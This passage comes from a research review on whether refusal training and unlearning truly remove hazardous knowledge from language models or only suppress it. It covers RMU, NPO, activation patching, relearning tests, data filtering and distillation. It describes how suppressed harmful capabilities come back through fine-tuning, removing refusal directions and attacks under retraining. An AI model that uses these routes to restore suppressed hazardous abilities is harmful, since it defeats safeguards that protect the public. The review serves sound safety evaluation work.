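| Drift of refusal directions | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Successful attacks | 7% | 41% | 12% |

A drift of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, or a rotation of about 46 degrees. That is a large change, but projecting onto the old directions would still recover more than half of the signal. The benefit of the penalty suggests that the drift contributes to the loss of safety, although the penalty also slightly limits what the model can learn.

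The two accounts can be reconciled. Asif and Amiri measured how far the refusal code had moved, while Li and colleagues tested whether refusals could return. A code that has turned by 46 degrees and grown weaker may no longer trigger refusals reliably, but a little training could restore its connection to refusal. That would be partial relocation combined with suppression. Neither study compared its models with one that was never taught to refuse, so neither can show that fine-tuning removed refusal.

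Even harmless data can weaken refusal in an ordinary safety-trained model. Asif and Amiri found that 34–39% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded after the model was fine-tuned on school mathematics. By contrast, the refusal-trained Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.12 after 400 harmless conversations. The models, data and tests all differed, so the single Llama 3 8B result does not guarantee that refusal training withstands harmless fine-tuning.

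### How deep the change goes

The evidence strongly suggests that ordinary refusal training suppresses a model's ability to give harmful answers rather than removing it. Arditi and colleagues brought back harmful answers without any further training, which is hard to explain unless the models had kept most of what they needed to produce them.

The methods also create little pressure to remove knowledge. Representation rerouting penalizes changes to activations on ordinary text, and the probe-guided training penalizes changes to the model's predictions. These penalties protect the knowledge a toxin procedure shares with ordinary chemistry, much like the pull towards the old weights in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

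The best evidence for a deeper change comes from circuit breakers and training against updated probes. Both changed how the model represented harmful text, and the probe-trained models kept their safe behaviour when the researchers removed the refusal directions. Refusal training can also change representations, as Pan and colleagues found when new directions appeared in their model. But a model can keep a skill after its representations change. The probe-trained models gave harmful answers again after training on harmless data, and the circuit-breaker models could still produce them under attack.

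The case for suppression is weakest in how these studies score harmful answers. A judge that rates how harmful an answer looks may give a high score to a procedure that lacks a crucial detail, so refusal training could damage exact knowledge without affecting the scores. The similar virology scores of the GPT-6.2 Astra variants make large losses of this kind unlikely, at least for that model's safeguards. A more sensitive test would take one model before and after refusal training, switch off its refusals without further training, and compare both versions on technical questions with checkable answers.

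## Looking inside unlearned models

Unlearning should have a better chance than refusal training of removing the toxin procedure, because it targets the procedure directly, while refusal training puts little pressure on the model to change it. Researchers have examined unlearned models layer by layer to see whether the procedure is gone.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent minimizes the average log probability of the answers in the forget set:

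loss = average of log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The loss has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that each step can change the model by about the same amount even after the answer has become very improbable. The model soon loses its other abilities and writes gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with only the rejected responses. It minimizes

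loss = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

and π₀ is the original model's probability. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The weight starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer has become 10¹⁰ times less probable, and to 0.02 at 10²⁰. A 20-token answer reaches 10²⁰ when each token becomes only ten times less probable. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. This slower drift protects the model's other abilities. But because the weight falls, training pushes less against the answer once it is improbable, whether or not the model has lost the knowledge behind it.

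They tested NPO on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors that Goel and colleagues also used. Researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, then make it unlearn some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones has never seen the facts to be forgotten and can serve as a reference. When the task was to forget 20 authors, only NPO combined with training on the remaining authors largely preserved the model's other abilities while producing answers that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the reference model's.

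Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations directly. Before training, the researcher picks a random vector u of length 1. Training then minimizes

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

at one chosen layer, where x is text to forget, y is text to retain, h₀ is the original model's activation, and c and α are constants. The first term pulls the activations for all the forget-set text towards a single point, and the second keeps other activations in place. Training updates the weights of only a few layers, up to the chosen one, so the layers after it keep their old weights but receive very different input.

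In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to the chat model Zephyr-7B and tested it with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 28.8% in biology and from 44.8% to 28.0% in cybersecurity, while accuracy on a general test of 57 subjects fell only from 58.5% to 56.9%.

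If RMU fully reached its target, all forget-set text would produce the same activation at the chosen layer, erasing the differences between texts there. But a model can fail these tests without losing any information. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a version that trains each activation towards h₀(x) + c·u, its old value plus a fixed shift. If training reached that target exactly, subtracting c·u would recover the old activations. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP still fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with this version.

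The direction of the shift hardly matters for unlearning. A random direction is almost certainly unrelated to any particular concept. A bound proved by Dang and colleagues implies that, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the chance of its cosine with a given concept direction exceeding 0.1 is below three in a billion. Shifting the activations along a direction for truthfulness worked nearly as well as using a random one, reducing accuracy to 28.2%, and also made the model more truthful on a separate test. By contrast, training the model to erase a random direction left its accuracy at 50.2%. These results suggest that misdirection works mainly by overwhelming the later layers with a signal they can't use.

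### Comparing activations before and after

A simple way to see how deeply unlearning changes a model is to compare its activations on the same text before and after. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) did this with cosine similarity and reports that similarity stayed very high through the first two thirds of the layers, then dropped sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves the underlying encoding of the knowledge largely intact.

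High similarity between the original and unlearned models' activations is weak evidence that the unlearned model still represents the targeted knowledge. Deleting a component that makes up 1% of an activation's squared length leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, and a single fact about one author may take up no more than that 1%.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations:

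CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations for the same inputs, with one input per row and the averages subtracted. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation, a shift or a uniform change of scale, so a representation that has only been rotated doesn't look lost. But CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so it can miss small changes. It also depends on the layer. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), CKA similarity to a retrained model distinguished the unlearning methods much better at the second-to-last layer than at earlier ones.

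A third tool, the logit lens, is used to look for the answer itself in a model's earlier layers. In its last step, a model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix to give every possible token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare unlearning at different depths. Unlearning at layer 30 left the targeted answers about as readable as before. Unlearning at a layer chosen for the purpose cut their recall to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi, and the paper concludes that the knowledge is gone.

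That conclusion depends on a fixed decoder, which has the same weakness as a frozen probe. The decoder can also miss some directions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that moving along a direction doesn't change the output probabilities if it adds the same amount to every token's score.

### Patching activations into the original model

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) replaces the fixed matrix with the later layers of the original model, which can decode more from a model's activations. Its Unlearning Depth Score uses three models: the original, which learned about all 200 authors; a reference, trained without the 20 to be forgotten; and the unlearned model.

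All three models process a question followed by its correct answer, so each predicts every answer token from the question and the correct answer tokens before it. The researchers record the original model's log probability for each token in the key part of the answer, such as a name or a book title.

They then run the original again, but at one layer they replace its activations with the reference model's, at the positions that predict the key tokens. The original's remaining layers process the replacements and predict the answer. The drop in log probability, averaged over the tokens, is the damage from the reference:

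D_ref(l) = average of [log p(original) − log p(original with the reference's layer l)]

A large drop means the original model's activations at layer l contain information about the author that the reference model's don't. The researchers ignore any layer where the drop is 0.05 or less.

Next, they do the same with activations from the unlearned model, which gives D_unl(l). If unlearning has removed the fact at that layer, these activations should do as much damage as the reference's. If the fact is intact, they should do almost none. The share erased at layer l is

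E(l) = D_unl(l) / D_ref(l), limited to the range 0 to 1

The final score gives more weight to layers where the reference does more damage:

score = Σ D_ref(l) · E(l) / Σ D_ref(l)

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's activations are no more useful than those of a model that never learned the fact.

The first round of patching is also a control. The original model knows the answer, so its later layers could supply some of it regardless of the activations they receive. D_ref shows how well those layers do with activations from a model that lacks the fact, so the score doesn't count their own knowledge as knowledge left in the unlearned model.

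### A fact that looked erased

Lee and colleagues tested one of the forgotten facts, that a certain author writes historical fiction, in a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The table shows the damage at several layers as the drop in log probability per token. For the logit lens, the drop is measured against the original model's activations at the same layer, read with the same output matrix.

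| Layer | Logit lens, reference | Logit lens, unlearned | Patching, reference | Patching, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 2.47 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 (last) | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.71 | 0.44 |

With the logit lens, the fact appears completely erased from layer 7 to layer 13, but patching indicates much less erasure. At layer 11, patching in the reference model's activations multiplies the probability of a typical answer token by 0.43, while patching in the unlearned model's activations multiplies it by 0.92. Across all the layers included in the score, the fact's erasure score is 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with patching.

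Lee and colleagues propose that unlearning shifted the code, so that the fixed output matrix could no longer decode the answer, but the original model's later layers could still recover it from the shifted activations. The two methods agree at the last layer because no later layers remain. In the logit lens results for layers 11 and 13, the unlearned model looks further from the answer than a model that never learned it, which suggests that training pushed the activations away from the answer without removing the information.

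### How reliable the score is

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other measures. They first tested faithfulness, which is the AUC for distinguishing 30 models trained on the 20 authors from 30 trained without them.

| Measure | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 |
| Truth Ratio (compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers) | 0.947 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 |
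| CKA | 0.648 |

CKA did worst of all 20, so greater similarity to a never-trained model is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

To test whether the measures were stable, they then took 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods with various settings, and either compressed them to 4 bits or trained them briefly on the forgotten data. The depth score was the most stable overall, with a combined stability score of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for the logit lens and 0.03 for CKA. The depth score was also close to the expected 0.5 for reference models trained without data on half of the 20 authors. It was 0.50 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.46 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

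The faithfulness test is easier than the task the score is meant for. Its 60 models differed in their training data, but none had gone through unlearning, which can distort a code without removing the information. The test therefore doesn't show how often the score would wrongly indicate that a distorted code is missing.

That mistake is possible because the original model's later layers were trained to read the original representation. They could still decode the shifted activations in the historical-fiction example, but they might fail after a larger shift. A low score is therefore good evidence that a fact survives, while a high score could mean either that the fact was removed or that its representation moved too far for those layers to decode. The second possibility is an obvious concern with RMU, which deliberately moves activations a long way. An alignment map fitted on neutral text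 wouldn't help much, because the second term of RMU's loss keeps activations for such text close to their original values.

The main experiments also used a single benchmark and a model with 1 billion parameters. The answers were short, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to long answers or multi-step reasoning, such as a procedure for making a toxin. Outside a benchmark, a reference model may not exist. A researcher can then skip the first round and average D_unl over all the layers, which ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full method (a rank correlation of 0.994). But without a reference for how much damage would count as full removal, the researcher can tell only which of two models retains less, not whether either retains anything.

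### Training a new decoder for every layer

Another approach is to train a decoder for the new representation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* copies an unlearned model's output matrix for each layer and retrains each copy on 80% of the questions in the forget set. Each copy must then generate answers to the remaining 20%, which is harder than picking one of four options, as a linear probe does. In one example, models unlearned with three different methods gave the wrong year for an event in a news story, but decoders at layer 28 of 31 produced the correct year, 2005, from all three.

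The new decoders changed the assessment of RMU the most. On the multiple-choice biology questions, an RMU model scored 31.2% and an NPO model scored 42.5%, so RMU seemed to have removed more hazardous knowledge. But when decoders had to write the answers, they recovered more of that knowledge from the RMU model than from the NPO model. RMU's low scores with linear probes, including those of Goel and colleagues, therefore probably reflect scrambled activations more than missing knowledge.

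The trained decoders may supply part of the answer themselves. Training and test data are split by question, so a decoder can learn about an author from some questions and use that knowledge on others. On the biology test, general knowledge may be enough for a partial answer. The comparison also lacks a model that was never trained on the material, which would show how well the decoders do when there is nothing to recover. This missing baseline matters less for the difference between RMU and NPO, because both models got the same kind of decoder.

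### Restoring forgotten image classes

Jang's study of image classifiers shows how much depends on where a restored signal comes from. For each image, it used a sparse autoencoder to compute the value of every feature specific to the forgotten class in the original and the unlearned network, then set the unlearned network's value to

f_unl + 10 · (f_orig − f_unl)

A factor of 1 would copy the original's value, so a factor of 10 goes far beyond it. After two of the treatments, networks that had recognized no birds then recognized 100% of them.

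But the same intervention also worked on a network retrained without pictures of birds, raising its accuracy from 0% to between 96% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. The retraining had started from a checkpoint trained on a very large image collection, and Jang concludes that the bird features came from that earlier training. The retrained network is therefore a poor reference for how a network never trained on birds would behave.

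A more basic problem is that the restored values come from the original network, which can recognize birds. The experiment therefore shows that the unlearned network's later layers still respond to a bird signal when given one, but not that its earlier layers still produce one. This is good evidence that the readout is intact, but weaker evidence that the information survived. EU-K, the only method that showed no restoration at any layer, resets some of the network's layers and retrains them. If those are the later layers, the reset may have destroyed the readout and left the earlier features unchanged.

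*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trains linear probes on the unlearned networks' own features, so the signal comes from those networks. The probes recovered the forgotten classes. The unlearning methods had mainly turned the final classifier's weights away from those classes and left the features below in place. This is better evidence of suppression, although features learned from other classes might also let a probe separate a class the network had never seen.

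### Erasing a signal at one layer

Even a successful erasure at one layer may not last through later layers. Rupa and Andy (*Probe-Geometry Alignment*, 2026) trained probes to distinguish passages that a model had memorized, such as the opening of a common software licence, from paraphrases it had not memorized. They tested each probe on a passage left out of its training, so it had to detect a general sign of memorization. To control for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of probes that distinguished between two sets of paraphrases.

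In Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, the remaining gap was largest after layer 4, at 0.64. Erasing the probe's direction at that layer cut the gap there to 0.16. But part of the signal had returned by layer 6, and the average gap across all layers fell only from 0.32 to 0.19. The later layers had apparently reconstructed the signal from other information.

The model could also still recite the passages almost as well as before. The log probability of the text fell by at most 0.116 per token, so the probe had been using a direction that the model hardly needed for recitation.

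Rupa and Andy next applied gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and training to reply "I don't know". The probe's accuracy at the last layer was 0.93 before treatment and did not change after any method except RMU, when it fell to 0.86. These figures are weak evidence of retained memory because the set of passages was small. With randomly shuffled labels, the best accuracy over five layers still reached about 0.93 one time in twenty. A network with random weights also showed an average gap of 0.19, more than half the trained model's.

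A test on a small artificial model is more convincing because it has a proper reference model. The researchers took a model that had memorized nine secrets and trained it to imitate the reference model, which had never seen them. Its probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.003%, but a probe still had an accuracy of 0.92, compared with at most 0.66 in the reference model. Learning to match the reference model's output had therefore not given the treated model the same internal representations. However, the treated model may have kept only the ability to recognize the memorized text, not the ability to produce it.

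Rupa and Andy's own unlearning method shrinks the difference along the probe's direction. In one model treated this way, a newly trained probe got every held-out passage wrong at the last layer. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, so an auditor who took the zero accuracy for complete erasure would be mistaken. Any accuracy well below chance is a sign that the information is still there.

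### Traces in the weights

Activations depend on the prompt, so some researchers look for knowledge in the weights instead. Each feed-forward layer of a transformer produces a weighted sum of vectors stored in its weights:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₖvₖ

The vectors vᵢ are the same for every prompt, while the network computes the coefficients mᵢ from the input. Multiplying vᵢ by the output matrix shows which words it makes more probable. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method to find vectors that each encode a specific concept, and built a benchmark of hundreds of them from two open models.

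Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. When the researchers deleted the vectors directly, the models lost the associated knowledge and became harder to attack. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work that found the same pattern in more detail. Fine-tuning changed the coefficients mᵢ in the last layers but left the stored vectors unchanged. DPO had much the same effect on the toxic-word vectors in GPT-2.

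Hong and colleagues could remove knowledge by deleting the vectors, so the knowledge depends on them. This makes their results some of the strongest evidence for suppression. But the benchmark covers only concepts that have a recognizable vector of their own, and a synthesis procedure that draws on much of chemistry may not have one.

Knowledge could also survive outside the feed-forward layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that attackers can recover erased knowledge partly because unlearning methods don't target the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Their method removes features related to the concept being erased from those vectors as well.

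### Which methods reach the deeper layers

Unlearning methods differ a good deal in how far they reach. Lee and colleagues picked the best settings for each of their eight methods, judging by forgetting, privacy and general ability but not by depth. They then measured the depth scores:

| Method | What the training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Lowers the correct token's score and imitates the original's other predictions | 0.87 |
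| AltPO | Prefers a plausible wrong answer to the correct one | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Works like NPO, but without the original model's probabilities and adjusted for answer length | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the correct answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Pulls activations towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | Lowers the correct answer's probability, with fading pressure | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.52 |
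| IdkNLL | Imitates "I don't know" | 0.25 |

In the test with 60 models, a cut-off of 0.77 best separated those that had learned about the authors from those that hadn't. Only UNDIAL and AltPO score above it here. It is doubtful that UNDIAL's high score reflects clean removal, because tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data gave very different results for the UNDIAL model and the never-trained reference. The depth score is capped at 1, so it doesn't distinguish a model that matches the reference from one with badly damaged activations.

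The training settings matter as much as the choice of method. When the researchers also considered depth, the best NPO model was trained with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ instead of 2×10⁻⁵, and its depth score was about 0.82. This fits the experiments on artificial grammars, in which hidden knowledge decayed sooner at higher learning rates.

The score also varies with the kind of question. One model trained to imitate "I don't know" averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions, based on only 21 examples, and below 0.05 on every other kind, including names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer, which requires a deeper change. It does not negate a person's name, so in their view the model can learn the new reply by changing only its output.

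Developers can also train against the hidden layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a method called PARS, which keeps updating a decoder at several layers and penalizes the model for whatever the decoder can recover:

loss = forgetting loss + α · loss on retained data − β · average decoder loss

When tested on the fictitious authors, the treated model leaked fewer forgotten answers than the NPO model, scoring 13.0 versus 18.6 on a measure of leakage. But after brief retraining on part of the forgotten data, both scored 20.4. On a news benchmark, PARS still did better than the other methods after retraining.

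Deeper changes can also damage related knowledge. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) made code-writing models forget outdated programming functions. NPO changed the models' internal representations little and left more of the old functions in use. SimNPO and RLFT changed the representations more and strongly suppressed the old functions, but also made the models worse at using current ones. Knowledge of how to make a toxin similarly overlaps with ordinary chemistry, so changes deep enough to remove it may also remove some ordinary chemistry knowledge.

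## Relearning tests and models that never had the knowledge

Probes, patching and trained decoders can miss knowledge that unlearning has moved or scrambled. Relearning tests avoid this problem by comparing how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge learn it. If the unlearned model has lost the toxin procedure, it should learn it no faster than the other model.

A fast recovery is still hard to interpret. If a researcher fine-tunes the model on questions about the toxin and it then answers them, the training may have revived the old knowledge or taught the model the answers.

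### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts to be forgotten into two groups, retrained the unlearned model on one group, and tested it on the other. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of an unrelated one, so if the model recovers the untaught facts, they must still have been in its weights. Zheng and colleagues likewise retrained a model on half of their fictional people and tested it on the rest.

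Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions on hazardous knowledge from WMDP with the overlapping ones removed, and questions from general subjects that have little in common. They retrained the model on 628 questions at a time and tested it on 157 others. They had the model unlearn the facts as plain text but tested it with multiple-choice questions, so that it couldn't pass by forgetting only one format.

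The experiments tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on retained data. Each method's strength was set so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. After retraining, accuracy on the unlearned facts was at least 88% of the original model's in every case. Even when RMU was made strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining still recovered many of the years it had been trained to forget.

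The 88% is a simple ratio of two accuracies, so it gives the model credit for lucky guesses and for anything it picks up about the test format. Subtracting the score of a never-trained reference corrects for both. Take an invented example in which all three models get the same retraining. The original model then scores 70%, the unlearned model 62% and the reference 33%. The share of the knowledge that the unlearned model retained is

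(62 − 33) / (70 − 33) ≈ 78%

The simple ratio would be 62/70, or 89%. The gap is wider for a model that has lost all the knowledge, which would score 0% by the corrected measure but 47% by the simple ratio. The corrected figure of 78% is imprecise. If each accuracy came from 314 independent answers, the number in two of Deeb and Roger's test runs, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

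Deeb and Roger measured such a reference for a fourth set of facts, made-up birthdays that they first taught the model by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the other two methods had simple ratios below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that knew none would have had a ratio of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed almost all of the birthdays.

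Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially than those learned in pretraining and are easier to reverse. A model learns toxin chemistry mainly in pretraining, so tests on newly taught facts, including the benchmark of fictitious authors behind the Unlearning Depth Score, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be in practice.

Retraining might also fail to reveal hidden facts if a model hides each one separately. To check, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to forget some people's birthdays while remembering others'. The frozen layers must still have contained the forgotten birthdays. After this training, accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays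 raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test therefore detected fairly selective hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect that it could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

The split also requires facts that don't help to predict one another, so it works poorly for skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. A toxin procedure has a similar problem because its steps draw on the same chemistry, so learning some of them would help with the rest. For such skills, there is no good substitute for a reference model that was never trained on them.

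### Four outcomes of unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort the results of unlearning into four regimes, based on whether the model's other abilities suffer and whether the forgetting is reversible, meaning that relearning restores the lost ability. Their main experiments covered six methods and two models, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B. To test for relearning, they usually retrained each model briefly on the forget set itself.

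A single request to forget some scientific abstracts or code usually produced reversible forgetting with limited damage. In one case, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 71.0%, and relearning brought it back to about 77%. A series of 100 requests did far more harm. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9% on the text to be forgotten and 65.5% on the text to be retained:

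| Learning rate during unlearning | Forgotten text, after unlearning | Forgotten text, after relearning | Retained text, after unlearning | Retained text, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The first two rows show reversible forgetting with widespread damage, and the last shows irreversible forgetting. The recovery on forgotten text is weak evidence by itself, because the model was retrained on that text and ended up above its original score. The recovery on retained text is more convincing because the relearning data didn't include that text, so most of the ability to predict it must have survived in the weights.

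Jailbreaks, compression and prompts containing examples all failed to restore the collapsed models that recovered with relearning. A model can therefore resist every prompt a tester tries and still have nearly all of its old abilities. Before any relearning, activations distinguished the recoverable models from the irrecoverable one better than accuracy did. The average activation shift was about 10 to 12 units in the two recoverable models and 133 in the irrecoverable one, although all three had very low accuracy.

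The fourth regime, lasting loss of the target with little other damage, is what developers want. Xu and colleagues never saw it in their main experiments, where relearning on as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They found one possible case, using a method that updates selected influential weights, but the relearning data in that test excluded the forget set. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But the other damage was substantial, with accuracy on retained text falling from 65.5% to 51.4%. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", though it might not have lasted if the relearning data had included the forget set.

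The boundaries between the regimes are also loose. One of their examples of reversible forgetting is NPO after six requests, where accuracy on the forgotten text was about 71% both before and after relearning.

Other studies found the same conflict between lasting forgetting and general ability. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and concludes that unlearning tends either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version, whose changes were concentrated on the target, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so they would have looked like the best cases of removal on a relearning test alone.

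### Recovery from unrelated text

Sometimes a model regains a lost ability after training on unrelated text, as the probe-trained Llama model did after 400 harmless conversations. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but the suppression quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text.

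Training on unrelated text doesn't always restore the knowledge, though. Dang and colleagues found that unrelated text failed to restore hazardous knowledge in models treated with representation misdirection, while a small number of samples from the forget set or a related subject restored it fully. Xu and colleagues also found that models recovered more slowly when trained on unrelated or retained text than on the forget set.

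*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a mild relearning test can mislead. Some models that had unlearned fictitious authors seemed robust when the researchers retrained them only on facts about the remaining authors, but reproduced most of the forgotten content when the training data also included the forget set. Retraining only on unrelated text can therefore show that knowledge survived, but a failure to recover it is weak evidence that it is gone. Adding the forget set makes the test stronger, but researchers then need a reference model that never had the knowledge, to account for what a model learns from the retraining data.

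### Models trained on filtered data

The strongest evidence that a model can durably lack knowledge comes from models that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that might teach hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8 to 9% of all documents. Performance on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

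O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no effect on their knowledge of hazardous biology. A model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers used versions of WMDP without its known shortcuts.

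Filtering supplies the never-trained reference. It prevents a model from learning something, so it isn't an example of fine-tuning that removes a capability. The large gap between filtered and suppressed models supports the view that suppressed models start with an advantage.

The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. Filtering was also much less reliable against toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, while a model can acquire general dispositions like these without learning any particular facts.

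Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

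The models were also fine-tuned on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and a model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. The small gap for document filtering shows that "never-trained" reference models differ, because a document filter can leave many medical passages in the data.

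Rathi and Radford's models also provide direct evidence that a model can recognize medical text without having medical knowledge. Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, although they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. The models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model.

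### Copying behaviour into fresh weights

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to get the same result from an existing model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether it is enough to make the existing model behave like one that never had the knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's predictions in both languages until the predictions almost matched. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same predictions.

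All three models now behaved almost identically, but the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two learned it. The model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference. The two imitators had copied the same behaviour and differed only in their starting weights, so the faster one's advantage must have come from something that remained from its starting weights. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

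This suggests a way to turn suppression into something closer to removal. A developer first makes a model unlearn a capability, then distils it by training a new model with random weights to copy its output. The new model learns the old one's visible behaviour but receives little of the suppressed capability. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent plus training on retained data, RMU, and a method that makes the model's predictions on forgotten material as uncertain as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in all three cases, sometimes making it nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

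The result depends on how well the first step works. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where its unlearned model solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. The method based on uncertainty did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%.

Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

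θ = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise and β sets its size. With α at 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1 they are entirely random. Raising α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computing power, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments make this plausible, since hidden rules there survived when training kept the weights near their old values and decayed when the weights wandered.

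The evidence from an ordinary pretrained model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This explanation is reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

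### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Researchers can also prepare for removal before pretraining begins. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for the knowledge they planned to delete. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. When it trained on text labelled as safe, the researchers set those weights to zero, so the rest of the network had to learn to work without them. Unlabelled text could update all the weights. After training, the researchers deleted the reserved weights.

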